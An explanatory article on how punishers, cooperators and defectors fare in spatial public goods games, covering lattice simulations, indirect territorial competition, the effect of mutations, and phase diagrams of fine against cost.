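# Second-order free-riders in spatial populations: how network structure protects punishers from cooperators who never punish

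## Why punishers lose when everyone meets everyone

Evolutionary game theory studies how behaviours spread through a population whose members tend to copy whoever is doing better. One standard problem is how groups sustain cooperation when people can contribute to something that benefits everyone, for example by joining a strike or limiting their catch in a shared fishery, but each does better by leaving this to others. Punishing those who contribute nothing can remove that advantage. However, punishing takes effort, and second-order free-riders, who contribute but leave the punishing to others, get the same protection with less effort. In simple models where everyone meets everyone, second-order free-riders displace the punishers and are then displaced by people who contribute nothing. The outcome is often different in models where players interact with and copy only their neighbours.

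### The game and its payoffs

The usual starting point is the public goods game. Each member of a group, here of five, decides whether to put one unit into a common pool. The pool grows by a factor r, the synergy factor, and all five members share it equally, including those who put nothing in. With r = 3.5, each member gains 2.5 if everyone contributes and nothing if no one does. But a contributor gets back only r/5 = 0.7 from their own unit, so they lose 0.3 by contributing, whatever the others do. Contributing brings a net loss as long as r is smaller than the group size. A player who keeps the unit and still takes a share is called a free-rider or, in these models, a defector.

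Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) proposed that people will act for a common interest if a separate reward or penalty, a "selective incentive", applies to each of them individually. Oliver (1980), in *Rewards and Punishments as Selective Incentives for Collective Action*, asked why anyone would supply the penalty, a question Olson had neglected. Whoever punishes a shirker bears the burden of doing so, but the whole group gains if the shirker reforms. Punishing is thus a contribution to a public good and, in Oliver's words, "subject to the free-rider problem". Frohlich and Oppenheimer had already dismissed selective incentives altogether on these grounds in 1970. Oliver thought that went too far, because punishing and contributing require different sacrifices and bring different benefits, so one can be worthwhile where the other is not. Oliver also noticed that as more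 people cooperate, there are more people to reward but fewer to punish, and none once everybody cooperates, an asymmetry that later models include.

The psychologist Toshio Yamagishi described the problem in the title of a 1986 paper, *The Provision of a Sanctioning System as a Public Good*, and Heckathorn (1989) used its now-standard name in *Collective Action and the Second-Order Free-Rider Problem*. Price and colleagues (2002), citing Yamagishi among others, concluded that second-order free-riders should be fitter than punishers, which makes it hard to see how a disposition to punish could have evolved.

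To make this precise, take three strategies. A cooperator contributes and never punishes. A punisher contributes and also pays to fine defectors. A defector does neither. Perc, Jordan and colleagues (2017), in *Statistical physics of human cooperation*, give the payoffs in a commonly used form, which for a group of five is:

- cooperator: r × (contributors)/5 − 1
- punisher: r × (contributors)/5 − 1 − (γ/4) × (defectors)
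- defector: r × (contributors)/5 − (β/4) × (punishers)

"Contributors" means cooperators and punishers together. The fine is β and the cost of imposing it is γ. Both are divided by four, the number of other group members, so in one group a defector loses at most β (when all four others punish) and a punisher spends at most γ (when all four others defect).

Suppose a group has two cooperators, one punisher and two defectors, with r = 3.5, β = 0.8 and γ = 0.4. The cooperators and the punisher each contribute one unit, the pool is multiplied to 10.5, and everyone receives 2.1. The cooperators net 1.1. The punisher loses another 0.1 for punishing each of the two defectors and nets 0.9. Each defector loses 0.2 from being punished and keeps 1.9, the highest payoff in the group.

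Neither defector would gain by reforming, since contributing has a net cost of 0.3 and would save a fine of only 0.2. If one of the cooperators also started punishing, the fine would rise to 0.4 and a defector would gain by reforming, so punishment can work in this game when enough people do it. But the new punisher's payoff would drop from 1.1 to 0.9, and if a defector then reformed, the cooperator who still didn't punish would receive the same extra 0.7 as everyone else.

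Whatever the numbers, a punisher's payoff is a cooperator's payoff minus a term that is never negative. A punisher therefore never earns more than a cooperator in the same group, and earns as much only if the group has no defectors.

### The collapse in a well-mixed population

In a well-mixed population, anyone is equally likely to meet anyone else. Cooperators and punishers therefore face the same mix of partners on average, so the comparison within one group also holds for the whole population. If defectors make up a share d of a large population, punishers earn γd less than cooperators. Cooperators earn more than defectors only if the average fine exceeds the net cost of contributing, that is, if β times the share of punishers is greater than 1 − r/5. With the numbers above, this requires punishers to make up more than 37.5% of the population.

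When each strategy starts with a third of the population, defectors earn 1.60 per group on average, cooperators 1.57 and punishers 1.43. Players copy those who earn more, so punishers decline fastest. As they disappear, fines become rarer, and the defectors' lead over the cooperators widens from 0.03 towards 0.3, its value without fines. Cooperators then decline as well. Eventually everyone defects and earns nothing, although a population of contributors would earn 2.5 each. *Punish, but not too hard* (Helbing, Szolnoki and colleagues, 2010) describes non-punishing cooperators as crowding out the punishers on whom their own survival depends.

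Starting with many more punishers only delays this. In a population made up almost entirely of punishers, a stray defector loses close to 0.8 in fines to save 0.3 and soon vanishes. But once the defectors are gone, punishers and cooperators earn exactly the same, and their shares change by chance (neutral drift). Whenever a few defectors reappear, the punishers lose some of their payoff by fining them and the cooperators don't, so the ratio of punishers to cooperators falls slightly, and no payoff difference raises it again. Eventually the punishers' share falls below 37.5%, and the next defectors to appear can spread. *Reward & Punishment*, an online simulation laboratory (Hauert, 2005), illustrates this with groups of ten. The population may stay cooperative for a long time, but random shocks eventually carry it into the region where defectors take over.

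### Remedies that keep the population mixed

Theorists have proposed several repairs that need no spatial structure, including reputation. In Hauert's model, players sometimes learn that their partners do not punish and then defect against them, so a reputation for punishing is valuable. The population then settles on either punishing or defecting, depending on where it starts. Punishers might also benefit from being admired, though *Punishment in the public goods game is evaluated negatively* casts doubt on this. Fowler (2005), in *Altruistic punishment and the origin of cooperation*, combined two other repairs, letting players stay out of the game for a small fixed income and letting punishers fine cooperators who do not punish. Staying out pays more than universal defection, which gives contributors a chance to spread, and punishers who enter at that point can take over and hold the population.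 This invites a regress, since someone has to fine those who fail to fine the non-punishers. Fowler lets punishers fine them too, at a rate that can be arbitrarily small. Some field evidence suggests that people think this way. Mathew (2017), in *How the Second-Order Free Rider Problem Is Solved in a Small-Scale Society*, used short fictional scenarios with the Turkana of Kenya, whose informal sanctions sustain participation in warfare, and found punitive feelings towards people who leave the sanctioning to others. Whether the option to stay out sustains cooperation depends on who can punish whom. García and Traulsen (2025), in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, compare versions of the model with this option and report that cooperation collapses if everyone may punish everyone, including those who stay out, and returns if those who stay out can neither punish nor be punished.

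A more recent result qualifies the claim that punishers must lose in a mixed population. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns*, let the synergy factor vary with the make-up of the group, in a finite population where payoffs only weakly influence copying and players very rarely switch strategy spontaneously. If the return depends only on how many members contribute (a fixed r is the simplest case) and the fine exceeds the cost of imposing it, punishers are more common than cooperators in the long run, at any level of return. Because spontaneous switching is so rare, the population never holds more than two strategies at once, so cooperators cannot benefit from punishers' work while defectors are present. Each kind of contributor faces defectors without the other, and punishers do better against them. Punishers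 do not necessarily outnumber defectors, however. For that to happen in a population of 100 in groups of five, with a fine of 0.1 and a cost of 0.01 per defector, the formula requires a return of about 4.6 in a group where everyone contributes. The leads are also small, because weak selection keeps all three shares close to a third. Still, both kinds of contributor do better when they are kept apart, which happens here because they do not face defectors at the same time.

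### The same game on a lattice

Spatial models keep the payoffs but drop the assumption that everyone meets everyone. Helbing, Szolnoki and colleagues (2010), in *Evolutionary establishment of moral and double moral standards through spatial interactions*, used what has become a common design. Each site on a square lattice holds one player, and the lattice wraps around at the edges so that every player has four nearest neighbours. A group consists of a player and those four neighbours. Each player therefore belongs to five overlapping groups, one centred on themselves and one on each neighbour, and plays the game in all five. A player's total payoff is the sum from the five games, so it depends directly on only twelve of the tens of thousands of other players.

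Strategies spread by imitation. The simulation repeatedly draws a random pair of neighbours, and one of them adopts the other's strategy with probability

1/(1 + exp[(own payoff − neighbour's payoff)/K]).

The constant K sets the amount of noise in copying. As K approaches zero, players always copy a neighbour who earns more and never one who earns less. When K is very large, they copy with a probability close to one half, whatever the neighbour earns. Helbing and colleagues set K = 0.5, as do many later studies. At that value, a player has an 88% chance of copying a neighbour who earns one unit more and a 12% chance of copying one who earns one unit less. If both earn the same, the chance is exactly one half, which allows neutral drift.

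Simulations start with equal shares of each strategy placed at random and run until the shares settle. In one iteration, each player gets on average one chance to pass on its strategy, and simulations with some parameter values take up to ten million iterations. The lattices must also be large, because a strategy can die out by chance on a small one. The main results use lattices with 200 to 1,200 sites on a side.

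The lattice changes who is next to whom, but it does not remove the punisher's disadvantage. Suppose the cooperator and the punisher from the example above are neighbours, and the punisher earns 0.2 less in all five of their groups. The punisher's total is then one unit lower, so the punisher copies the cooperator with a probability of 88%, and the cooperator copies the punisher with a probability of 12%.

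The effect is easiest to see without punishers. Imitation between neighbours produces patches of players with the same strategy, and cooperators inside a patch share mostly with one another. This advantage is called network reciprocity. Where cooperators and defectors meet along a straight front, the five groups of a cooperator at the front receive 18 contributions in total, and those of the defector opposite receive 7. At r = 3.5 the cooperator's total payoff is 18 × 0.7 − 5 = 7.6, and the defector's is 7 × 0.7 = 4.9. Cooperators at such a front have the higher payoff whenever r exceeds about 2.3, whereas in a well-mixed population r must exceed five before contributing raises a player's own payoff.

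Fronts do not stay straight, though. A single defector surrounded by cooperators has four contributors in each of its five groups and earns 14 at r = 3.5, while each adjacent cooperator earns 11.1. Neighbors will probably copy the defector, but the new defectors then leave one another with fewer contributors and lower payoffs. Copying errors and the random start keep producing uneven fronts and isolated defectors, so the value of r at which cooperators can survive against defectors has to be found by simulation.

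*Topology independent impact of noise on cooperation in spatial public goods games* (Szolnoki, Perc and Szabó, 2009) maps these limits for several lattices and noise levels. On the square lattice with groups of five and K = 0.5, cooperators need r above about 3.74 to survive alongside defectors and above about 5.49 to eliminate them. With less noise, the survival threshold falls further. Perc and colleagues treat 3.74 as the dividing line between harsh and lenient conditions for cooperation.

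The upper threshold is above five, so the lattice also protects defectors to some extent. At r = 5.2, a well-mixed population would end up all cooperators, but on the lattice a lone defector among cooperators still earns 20.8, while its neighbours each earn 18.9.

At r = 3.5, a lattice of cooperators and defectors ends with only defectors, as a well-mixed population does. Adding punishers can change that outcome. A punisher never earns more than a cooperator with the same partners, but once patches have formed, punishers and cooperators usually have different partners.

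## Punishers and cooperators on a square lattice

At r = 3.5, cooperators die out among defectors even on a lattice, so punishers who can survive there have no lasting rivals among the contributors. At r = 4.4, cooperators can live alongside defectors indefinitely without help, and punishers have to displace them. Helbing and colleagues used r = 4.4 in the run that shows this displacement most clearly. They set both the fine β and the cost γ to 0.1, which is small compared with the payoffs. A lone defector surrounded by punishers earns 17.6 from its five groups and loses only 0.5 to fines.

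The lattice has 100 × 100 sites. Four strategies start with a quarter of the sites each, scattered at random: cooperators, punishers, defectors, and defectors who pay to fine other defectors. The last kind has almost vanished after 100 iterations and plays no further part in this run. The balance among the other three changes several times:

- After 10 iterations, defectors are the most common.
- After 100, cooperators are the most common.
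- After 500, cooperators and punishers occupy separate patches, with defectors in between.
- After 1,000, each kind of patch is still contesting its borders with defectors.
- After 2,000, the cooperators are gone. Punishers hold most of the lattice, and a small share of defectors survives among them.

Other researchers, including Brandt, Hauert and Sigmund in 2003, had already put punishers on lattices. Helbing and colleagues used somewhat different copying rules, but they credit their new findings mainly to longer simulations and a wider search of parameters.

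### Why defectors surge and contributors recover

Take a defector and a contributor who are neighbours. The contributor pays 5 units over its five groups and gets r back from its own contributions (r/5 in each group). The two players share two groups, so the defector also receives 2r/5 from the contributor and gives nothing in return. If both have equally many other contributors around them, the defector leads by

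5 − r + 2r/5 = 5 − 3r/5.

At r = 4.4, the defector's payoff lead is 2.36 before any punishment, so a contributor who compares payoffs with the defector copies it with 99% probability. In a random arrangement, contributors and defectors have the same surroundings on average, so defectors spread quickly. Punishers do worst at this stage because fining the many defectors around them lowers their payoff further.

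Some clusters of contributors survive the initial spread of defection because, by chance, their members have enough other contributors nearby. Each extra contributor near a player adds r/5 = 0.88 to the player's payoff for every group they share, so three such additions are enough to reverse the defector's lead. The defectors end up mostly among other defectors and get low payoffs, so the surviving clusters expand. This effect, called network reciprocity, accounts for the recovery between iterations 10 and 100. It doesn't favour punishers over cooperators, because cooperators in a cluster get the same benefit and don't lose payoff by punishing.

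### How mixed islands become pure

The first surviving clusters often contain both cooperators and punishers, but they do not stay mixed. Helbing and colleagues explain in *Punish, but not too hard* that players away from the edge of a cluster have no one to punish, so both strategies earn the same and their shares drift until one disappears. This happens quickly in small clusters. The lost strategy cannot return from within the cluster, because players only copy their neighbours. In a run with r = 3.8, β = 0.3 and γ = 0.2, the clusters were still mixed after 10 iterations, but the two strategies had largely separated after 40. By iteration 150, punishers had replaced most of the cooperators.

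The drift between punishers and cooperators is neutral only away from defectors. A punisher on a straight front has seven defectors in its groups, counting each one once per shared group, so punishing lowers its payoff by 7γ/4, or 0.175 when γ = 0.1. The punisher then copies a neighboring cooperator with a probability of 59%, while the cooperator copies the punisher with a probability of 41%. Mixed clusters are therefore somewhat more likely to end up with only cooperators, which fits the cooperators' lead at iteration 100. The disadvantage is small enough that some clusters still end up with only punishers by chance, though fewer would if γ were much higher.

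Szolnoki and Perc (2013), in *Effectiveness of conditional punishment for the evolution of public cooperation*, tracked the sorting from a prepared initial state in which defectors surrounded a domain containing two kinds of punisher. One kind always imposed the full fine, and the other imposed a fine proportional to the number of other punishers in the group. The two kinds had begun to separate after 100 iterations, and after 1,000 they occupied isolated patches among the defectors. Sorting can therefore also occur between different kinds of punisher, and Szolnoki and Perc expect some of it wherever players imitate a limited set of neighbours.

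Once the patches are pure and defectors lie between them, punishers and cooperators stop competing directly. Players copy only their four nearest neighbours, so a punisher with no cooperator next to it cannot become one, however well cooperators are doing elsewhere. Cooperators also lose the benefit of others' punishing if the strip of defectors is at least three players wide. A punisher fines only defectors in its own groups, who are at most two steps away, so the defectors bordering on cooperators are not fined. Across a narrower strip, cooperators still get some protection without punishing.

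### Who does better against defectors

Once the two kinds of contributor have separated, the outcome depends on how each fares against defectors. The arithmetic below does not appear in the 2010 papers but follows directly from the published payoffs.

On a straight front, with 18 contributions to the contributor's groups and 7 to those of the defector opposite, the contributor leads by 11r/5 − 5. If the contributors are punishers, the defector also loses 7β/4 in fines and the punisher pays 7γ/4. The punisher's lead is then

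11r/5 − 5 + 7(β − γ)/4.

With r = 4.4, a cooperator leads by 4.68. A punisher leads by the same amount because β and γ are equal in this run, which makes the last term zero. Straight fronts therefore give punishers no advantage over cooperators here.

Stray defectors fare differently among punishers than among cooperators. A lone defector among punishers loses the full fine in each of its five groups, or 5β in all. Each punisher next to it shares only two of those groups and pays γ/4 in each, or γ/2 in all. In this run the defector loses 0.5 and each neighbour loses 0.05. A lone defector therefore earns 1.91 more than its neighbours among punishers, compared with 2.36 more among cooperators. It will probably spread in either case, but when it compares payoffs with a neighbour, it is more than twice as likely to copy a punisher (2.1%) as a cooperator (0.9%).

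These two cases belong to a general pattern. Each player has 25 places in its five groups, counting itself, so a punisher and a neighbouring defector have 50 between them. If fine and cost are equal and all contributors nearby are punishers, punishing changes the punisher's position relative to the defector by

(β/4) × (places filled by contributors − 25).

Punishing helps punishers if contributors fill more than half of the places and hurts them if contributors fill fewer. Contributors fill exactly half on a straight front (18 + 7 = 25 of 50) and 43 around a lone defector. This would explain the timing of the run. After 10 iterations most players are defectors, and punishers lose more by punishing than defectors lose in fines. Later, contributors are in the majority and most defectors are surrounded by them, so the same fine at the same cost helps punishers.

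Real fronts are ragged, which helps defectors more than the straight front suggests. If one defector advances one step into a straight front of cooperators, the cooperator directly ahead still earns more than it does, by 9r/5 − 5 = 2.92. But the cooperators on either side of the dent now have no more contributors around them than the defector has, so the defector earns 5 − 3r/5 = 2.36 more than they do. They will probably copy it, which widens the dent. When a cooperator juts out from the front, the defectors on either side also earn 2.36 more than it does. Contributors do well along a front only while they have clearly more contributors around them than the defectors opposite have, and any irregularity reduces that difference.

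*Coevolutionary success-driven multigames* (2014) reports simulations of a model based on the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player relative of the public goods game. Cooperators and defectors start in stripes 20 players wide. Cooperators gain ground at first in every setting, but as the boundaries between the stripes roughen, the invasion reverses in some settings and defectors eventually take over the whole population.

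The same can happen to punishers. In *Self-organization of punishment in structured populations*, Perc and Szolnoki (2012) started a lattice of punishers and defectors from a deliberately rough front, with r = 2.8 and a fine and cost of 7.4 each. The punishers would have led by 1.16 on a straight front, but from the rough one the defectors took over the whole lattice. The pattern above suggests why punishing didn't help. A punisher who juts out by one step has 13 defectors in its groups, counting each defector once per shared group. It incurs a punishment cost of 13γ/4, or about 24, while its share of the public good, net of its contributions, is less than 2. The straight-front formula is therefore useful for comparing punishers with cooperators, but it can be wrong about whether either will hold out against defectors.

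### Indirect territorial competition

In the run with r = 4.4, cooperators could have held out against defectors if there had been no punishers, losing some sites and winning others back. With punishers present, some of the sites that cooperators lose to defectors go to punishers instead of returning to cooperators. Punishers also lose sites to defectors, but they win them back more effectively than cooperators do. Sites therefore pass from cooperators to punishers even where the two are never neighbours. Helbing and colleagues called this an "indirect territorial battle", and later papers call it indirect territorial competition.

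A small advantage is enough for one strategy to eliminate the other, because the weaker strategy keeps losing territory until it disappears. The outcome can therefore change abruptly with the fine. In *Punish, but not too hard*, Helbing and colleagues found that punishers suddenly replace cooperators when the fine passes a threshold. As the fine rises further, the share of defectors declines gradually. Perc and colleagues describe indirect territorial competition as a common source of such jumps in evolutionary games on lattices.

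A jump of this kind requires two strategies that could each coexist with defectors on their own. Szolnoki and Perc note that this condition fails at r = 3.5, where cooperators die out with or without punishers. Cooperators and punishers therefore do not compete for territory, and punishers appear gradually as the fine rises. In Szolnoki and Perc's model, the two kinds of punisher compete instead. With a fine of 0.37 and a cost of 0.4, the milder kind won. How well a punisher does against defectors depends on what punishing achieves relative to its cost, so the harsher kind does not always win.

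### After the defectors have gone

A larger fine can eliminate the defectors, possibly while some cooperators remain. Punishers and cooperators then earn the same payoff everywhere, and their shares drift randomly across the whole lattice.

Physicists call this process the voter model. At each step, a randomly chosen individual adopts the opinion of a random neighbour. *Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) reviews the model's properties. On a lattice, the probability that an opinion takes over the whole population equals its initial share. The average time this takes grows as N ln N on a two-dimensional lattice of N players, so a lattice of 400 × 400 players needs more than 20,000 times as long as a cluster of 25. This is why small islands become uniform within tens of iterations, while the final contest between punishers and cooperators seems never to end.

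Dornic, Chaté and colleagues (2001) studied how patches change in the voter model in *Critical Coarsening without Surface Tension*. In many physical systems, surface tension straightens the boundaries between patches, so small patches shrink steadily and disappear. The voter model has no surface tension, so a large patch disintegrates as its boundary becomes rougher, instead of shrinking. The share of neighbouring pairs that disagree falls only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the number of iterations, so halving the share requires squaring t. If the share halves between iterations 100 and 10,000, it does not halve again until iteration 100 million.

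Because this process is slow, Helbing and colleagues ran simulations of up to ten million iterations on a 400 × 400 lattice. A shorter simulation would have suggested that punishers and cooperators coexist permanently. Helbing and colleagues report that punishers win this last contest because they are in the majority by the time the defectors disappear.

Punishers tend to displace cooperators, but not always. Once the defectors are gone, the punishers' only advantage is their numbers. If they hold 90% of the lattice at that point, cooperators have a 10% chance of taking over under the voter model. Szolnoki and Perc similarly describe the final contest between their two kinds of punisher, where the probability of each outcome depends on the ratio of the two strategies when the others die out. Punishers have good prospects because defectors reduced the number of cooperators earlier.

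### Rare mutations speed up the punishers' victory

If defectors give punishers their advantage, a steady supply of new defectors should restore it. Helbing, Szolnoki and colleagues (2010) tested this in *Defector-accelerated cooperativeness and punishment in public goods games with mutations* by adding mutations, in which players occasionally switch to a random strategy regardless of what their neighbours do. They expected frequent mutations to harm punishers, since a defector who appears inside a cluster of contributors can erode it.

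The main comparison began with a lattice of 1600 × 1600 sites, filled with 60% punishers, 40% cooperators and no defectors, and averaged the results over 100 runs. Without mutations, the shares hardly changed. A mutation rate of one in a million produces two or three mutations per iteration among the 2.56 million players. Fewer than one player in a thousand has mutated after 900 iterations, but the effect was large. Snapshots at 900, 1,200 and 10,000 iterations show defectors spreading through areas held by cooperators, and punishers then taking over those areas. The share of defectors rose briefly just before the punishers prevailed, then fell because defectors cannot remain numerous once punishers hold most of the lattice.

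Cooperators cannot survive against defectors at the synergy factor used in this study, 3.5, so a new defector can spread through an area of cooperators. It cannot spread through an area of punishers if the fine is high enough. Mutation produces defectors at the same rate in both areas, but only the cooperators lose territory to them.

When a few defectors reappear, the ratio of punishers to cooperators falls in a well-mixed population but rises on a lattice where the two occupy separate patches. There, a defector who appears among cooperators harms only cooperators.

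Only rare mutations help punishers. With a fine and cost of 0.6 each, punishers remained dominant up to a mutation rate of about one in a thousand. At rates of about one in a hundred or higher, the share of defectors rose quickly to nearly the whole population, because frequent random switching breaks up the clusters and makes the lattice resemble a well-mixed population. At rates close to one, imitation hardly matters and all four strategies are equally common. These limits depend on the ratio of fine to cost, and punishers withstand more mutation when the fine is larger. Below the limits, mutations change the speed of the process much more than its result.

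### Conditions for the punishers' victory

Helbing and colleagues conclude that the second-order free-rider problem has a natural explanation "without requiring additional assumptions", provided that interactions are local and punishment is large enough. The 2013 review *Evolutionary dynamics of group interactions on structured populations* likewise concludes that second-order free-riding "finds a natural solution" in structured populations. These conclusions are fair by comparison with the remedies for well-mixed populations, because the model includes no reputations, no option to stay out of the game, and no fines for cooperators who fail to punish. Helbing and colleagues obtained similar results with larger groups and on rewired networks.

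The 2010 paper gives the main conditions for this result. Defectors must be present for a time, because they reduce the number of cooperators. A lattice that starts with only punishers and cooperators, and has no mutations, changes only by drift. The fine must also be high enough relative to the cost. The table compares runs from the 2010 papers and from Perc and Szolnoki, with the leads at a straight front calculated from the formulas above.

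| r | Fine β | Cost γ | Cooperator's lead at a straight front | Punisher's lead at a straight front | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 4.68 | 4.68 | punishers and defectors |
| 4.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 4.68 | 4.33 | cooperators and defectors |
| 3.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 3.36 | 3.54 | punishers and defectors |
| 4.5 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 4.90 | 1.75 | cooperators and defectors |
| 1.7 | 5.0 | 2.5 | −1.26 | 3.12 | all three |

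The first two runs differ only in the cost of punishing, which rises from 0.1 to 0.3. At the higher cost, a punisher earns 0.35 less than a cooperator along a straight front. Against a lone defector, punishing still brings a relative gain of 5β − γ/2, which is also 0.35. This was evidently not enough, because the punishers died out. The fourth run, by Perc and Szolnoki, used the same lattice and the same kind of imitation as the successful runs. Punishing cost twice as much as it took from defectors, and the punishers quickly disappeared, leaving a stable mixture of cooperators and defectors.

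In the last run in the table, cooperators survive in another way. At r = 1.7, cooperators retreat before defectors even on a straight front, while punishers, with their fine of 5, advance and would easily beat defectors alone. But punishing lowers the payoff of a punisher on a front by 7γ/4, or about 4.4, so it will almost certainly copy a cooperator beside it. Where cooperators and punishers meet near defectors, cooperators therefore spread into the punishers' territory. Defectors then spread into the cooperators' territory and punishers into the defectors', and the cycle continues. Separation protects punishers only while cooperators stay out of reach, which they do not in this run. *Cyclic dominance in evolutionary games* (2014) lists this game as one of several on lattices in which three strategies displace one another in a cycle.

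Population size also matters, because punishers do badly at the start and are then especially likely to die out by chance. Perc and Szolnoki needed 7000 × 7000 sites to obtain the cycle from a random start. Szolnoki and Perc report that, close to some thresholds, ordinary punishers took more than a million iterations to prevail on a 1600 × 1600 lattice. They add that on smaller lattices these punishers could easily die out by chance, which would make the wrong strategy look like the stable winner.

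## How large the fine and how low the cost must be

Separation does not guarantee that punishers win. In the two runs at r = 4.4, they displaced the cooperators when punishing cost 0.1 and died out when it cost 0.3. To find where the outcome changes, Helbing and colleagues repeated the simulation for many combinations of fine and cost and mapped which strategies survive. Physicists call this map a phase diagram, and each region where the same set of strategies survives in the long run is a phase.

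The map in *Punish, but not too hard* is the easiest to read because the model has only cooperators, defectors and punishers. The three strategies start with equal shares on lattices of 400 to 3,000 sites a side, with r = 3.8 and K = 0.5. Results are averages over 5 to 30 runs of up to a million iterations each. As before, β is the most a defector can lose to fines in one group, and γ is the most a punisher can spend on punishing in one group. At r = 3.8, cooperators can just survive against defectors without punishers.

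### Raising the fine

As the fine rises from zero with the cost fixed at 0.1, the outcome changes twice. If the fine is very small, the punishers die out, and cooperators and defectors share the lattice as they would without punishment. At a threshold, punishers abruptly replace the cooperators and coexist with the defectors. The defectors' share then shrinks steadily and reaches zero at a fine of about 0.326. Beyond that point only punishers remain, so a larger fine makes no difference. The share of contributors never falls as the fine rises. The warning in the paper's title applies to a different model, in which defectors do the punishing.

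The first change is sudden because of indirect territorial competition, in which a small advantage is enough to take the whole lattice. *Competition of individual and institutional punishments in spatial public goods games* (Szolnoki, Szabó and Czakó, 2011) describes how, late in such simulations, areas where cooperators live with defectors compete with areas where punishers live with defectors. Raising the fine does not affect the first mixture, which contains no punishers, but it increases the punishers' share in the second. At some value of the fine, the second mixture therefore starts to expand into the first.

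Once the cooperators are gone, no rival mixture can displace the punishers and defectors, so their shares can adjust gradually. The two strategies can coexist at more than one value of the fine because, as Helbing and colleagues explain, the shape of their patches adapts. At r = 3.5 and a cost of 0.2, they coexist at fines of both 0.25 and 0.4, but their patches look different. Different shapes give players on a border different numbers of contributors and defectors as neighbours, which partly offsets the effect of changing the fine on their payoffs.

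The fine that eliminates defectors is too small to deter each individual defector. At r = 3.8, a lone defector among punishers earns 2.72 − 5β + γ/2 more than its neighbours. At the fine that eliminates defectors, this lead is still 1.14, so a neighbour who compares payoffs copies the defector with a probability of 91%. The fine would have to exceed 0.55 to remove the lead. Defectors die out at a fine well below that because they do badly in larger patches. On a straight front, the punishers lead by 3.76. Small patches of defectors therefore tend to grow and large ones tend to shrink, and defectors disappear when their patches usually die out before splitting into new ones. Defectors are harder to remove on a lattice than in a well-mixed population of punishers, where a fine of 0.24 is enough to make a rare defector earn less than everyone else.

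### What the exponent means

Close to the threshold, the defectors' share is proportional to

(0.326 − β)^0.584.

Halving the remaining distance to the threshold thus reduces the defectors' share by a third, and reducing the distance to a tenth cuts the share by about three quarters. Because the exponent is smaller than one, the share falls more and more steeply as the fine approaches the threshold, but without a jump.

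The value 0.584 comes from directed percolation, a family of models in which something spreads only from places where it is already present and cannot return once it has disappeared. Helbing and colleagues found that their measured shares fit this value well. *Phase diagrams for the spatial public goods game with pool-punishment* (Szolnoki, Szabó and Perc, 2011) explains the connection by comparing imitation to infection. A punisher "catches" defection from a neighbouring defector, and a defector "recovers" by copying a punisher. If recovery is fast enough compared with transmission, defection dies out and cannot return without mutations.

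The exponent that describes how defection disappears does not depend on the details of the game, but the fine at which it disappears does, so researchers have to find that threshold by simulation for each synergy factor and cost. Punishers can disappear in the same way. At r = 3.5, where cooperators always die out, punishers spread like an infection through a population of defectors when the fine is small. Szolnoki and colleagues report that both ends of the phase in which punishers and defectors coexist have the features of directed percolation, provided that the cost of punishing is low enough for the phase to exist.

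### Raising the cost

In the map for r = 3.8, a moderate fine lets punishers and defectors coexist only if the cost is below about 0.65. At higher costs, raising the fine does not change which strategies survive until it reaches a threshold, where the population switches directly from cooperators and defectors to punishers alone.

The payoffs may explain why the intermediate phase disappears. When a lone defector meets punishers, the fine counts ten times as much as the cost (5β against γ/2), so raising the fine by 0.01 offsets a 0.1 increase in the cost. On a straight front, where punishers face many more defectors, fine and cost count equally. A higher cost therefore barely raises the fine needed to remove the last defectors, but it considerably raises the fine punishers need to displace cooperators while defectors are still common. As the cost rises, the two thresholds move closer together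 and eventually meet.

The limit is lower when contributions bring a smaller return. At r = 3.5, Helbing and colleagues put it at a cost of 0.51. But the exact values are uncertain. Szolnoki, Szabó and Czakó mapped the same two synergy factors, and their limits, converted to the scale used here, are about 0.84 at r = 3.8 and 0.76 at r = 3.5. The region of coexistence narrows to a point, which probably makes its end hard to locate. In their map for r = 3.5, the end point lies at a fine of about 0.52. With a slightly larger fine, punishers on the lattice eliminate the defectors even though each act of punishment costs them almost one and a half times as much as it costs the defector.

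Making punishment more severe does not always help if the cost rises with the fine. Flores, Fernandes and colleagues (2020), in *Symbiotic behaviour in the Public Goods Game with altruistic punishment*, kept the fine and its cost equal and raised them together. Their players copy with less noise (K = 0.1) and earn payoffs only from the group centred on themselves, so the numbers are not directly comparable with those above. At r = 4, contributors eliminated defectors when each punisher imposed a fine of between about 0.1 and 0.4. Between 0.4 and 1, some runs ended with only contributors and others with only defectors. Defectors overran small clusters of punishers in this range, but a cluster that reached a critical size took over the lattice. The result of a sudden transition can therefore depend on whether a large enough cluster forms by chance.

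Above 1, contributors did well again because punishers and cooperators together formed arrangements that could survive against defectors, though neither could survive alone at these values. The cooperators' help was surprising, since they usually exploit punishers.

### Maps at other synergy factors

The 2010 paper on moral and double moral standards contains maps for r = 2.0, 3.5 and 4.4. Its simulations also include defectors who punish, but these defectors survive only in a narrow region at r = 3.5, where the cost of punishing is below 0.013. Otherwise, the maps look almost the same as those for three strategies. The table also includes the map for r = 3.8 and leaves out the narrow region.

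| r | Survivors at a small fine | Survivors at a medium fine, if the cost is low enough | Survivors at a large fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | defectors | no separate phase | punishers |
| 3.5 | defectors | punishers and defectors | punishers |
| 3.8 | cooperators and defectors | punishers and defectors | punishers |
| 4.4 | cooperators and defectors | punishers and defectors | punishers |

At r = 2.0, the population switches abruptly from defectors to punishers. At r = 3.5, as the fine rises, punishers first coexist with defectors and then eliminate them. At r = 4.4, punishers have to displace cooperators first. In all the maps, Helbing and colleagues found that punishers win if the fine is large enough, and that the required ratio of fine to cost falls as r rises.

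With the cost fixed at 0.1, punishers need a smaller fine as r rises. Szolnoki, Szabó and Czakó found that at r = 2.0, punishers beat defectors only with a fine above 0.978, nearly ten times the cost. At r = 3.8, a fine of 0.326, a little over three times the cost, removes the defectors. At r = 4.4, a fine equal to the cost is enough for punishers to displace cooperators, although some defectors remain. The fine can be smaller because contributors need less help when contributions bring a higher return. Without punishment, a contributor on a straight front earns 0.6 less than the defector opposite at r = 2.0, but 3.36 more at r = 3.8.

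The ratio of fine to cost is only a rough guide, because the ratio punishers need depends on the cost and can be low even when the fine is very large. At r = 2.0, raising the cost from 0.1 to 3.2 raises the fine at which punishers begin to advance against defectors from 0.98 to 3.99. The ratio falls from almost 10 to 1.25, while the difference between fine and cost falls only from 0.88 to 0.79. This fits the payoffs on a straight front, where only the difference matters.

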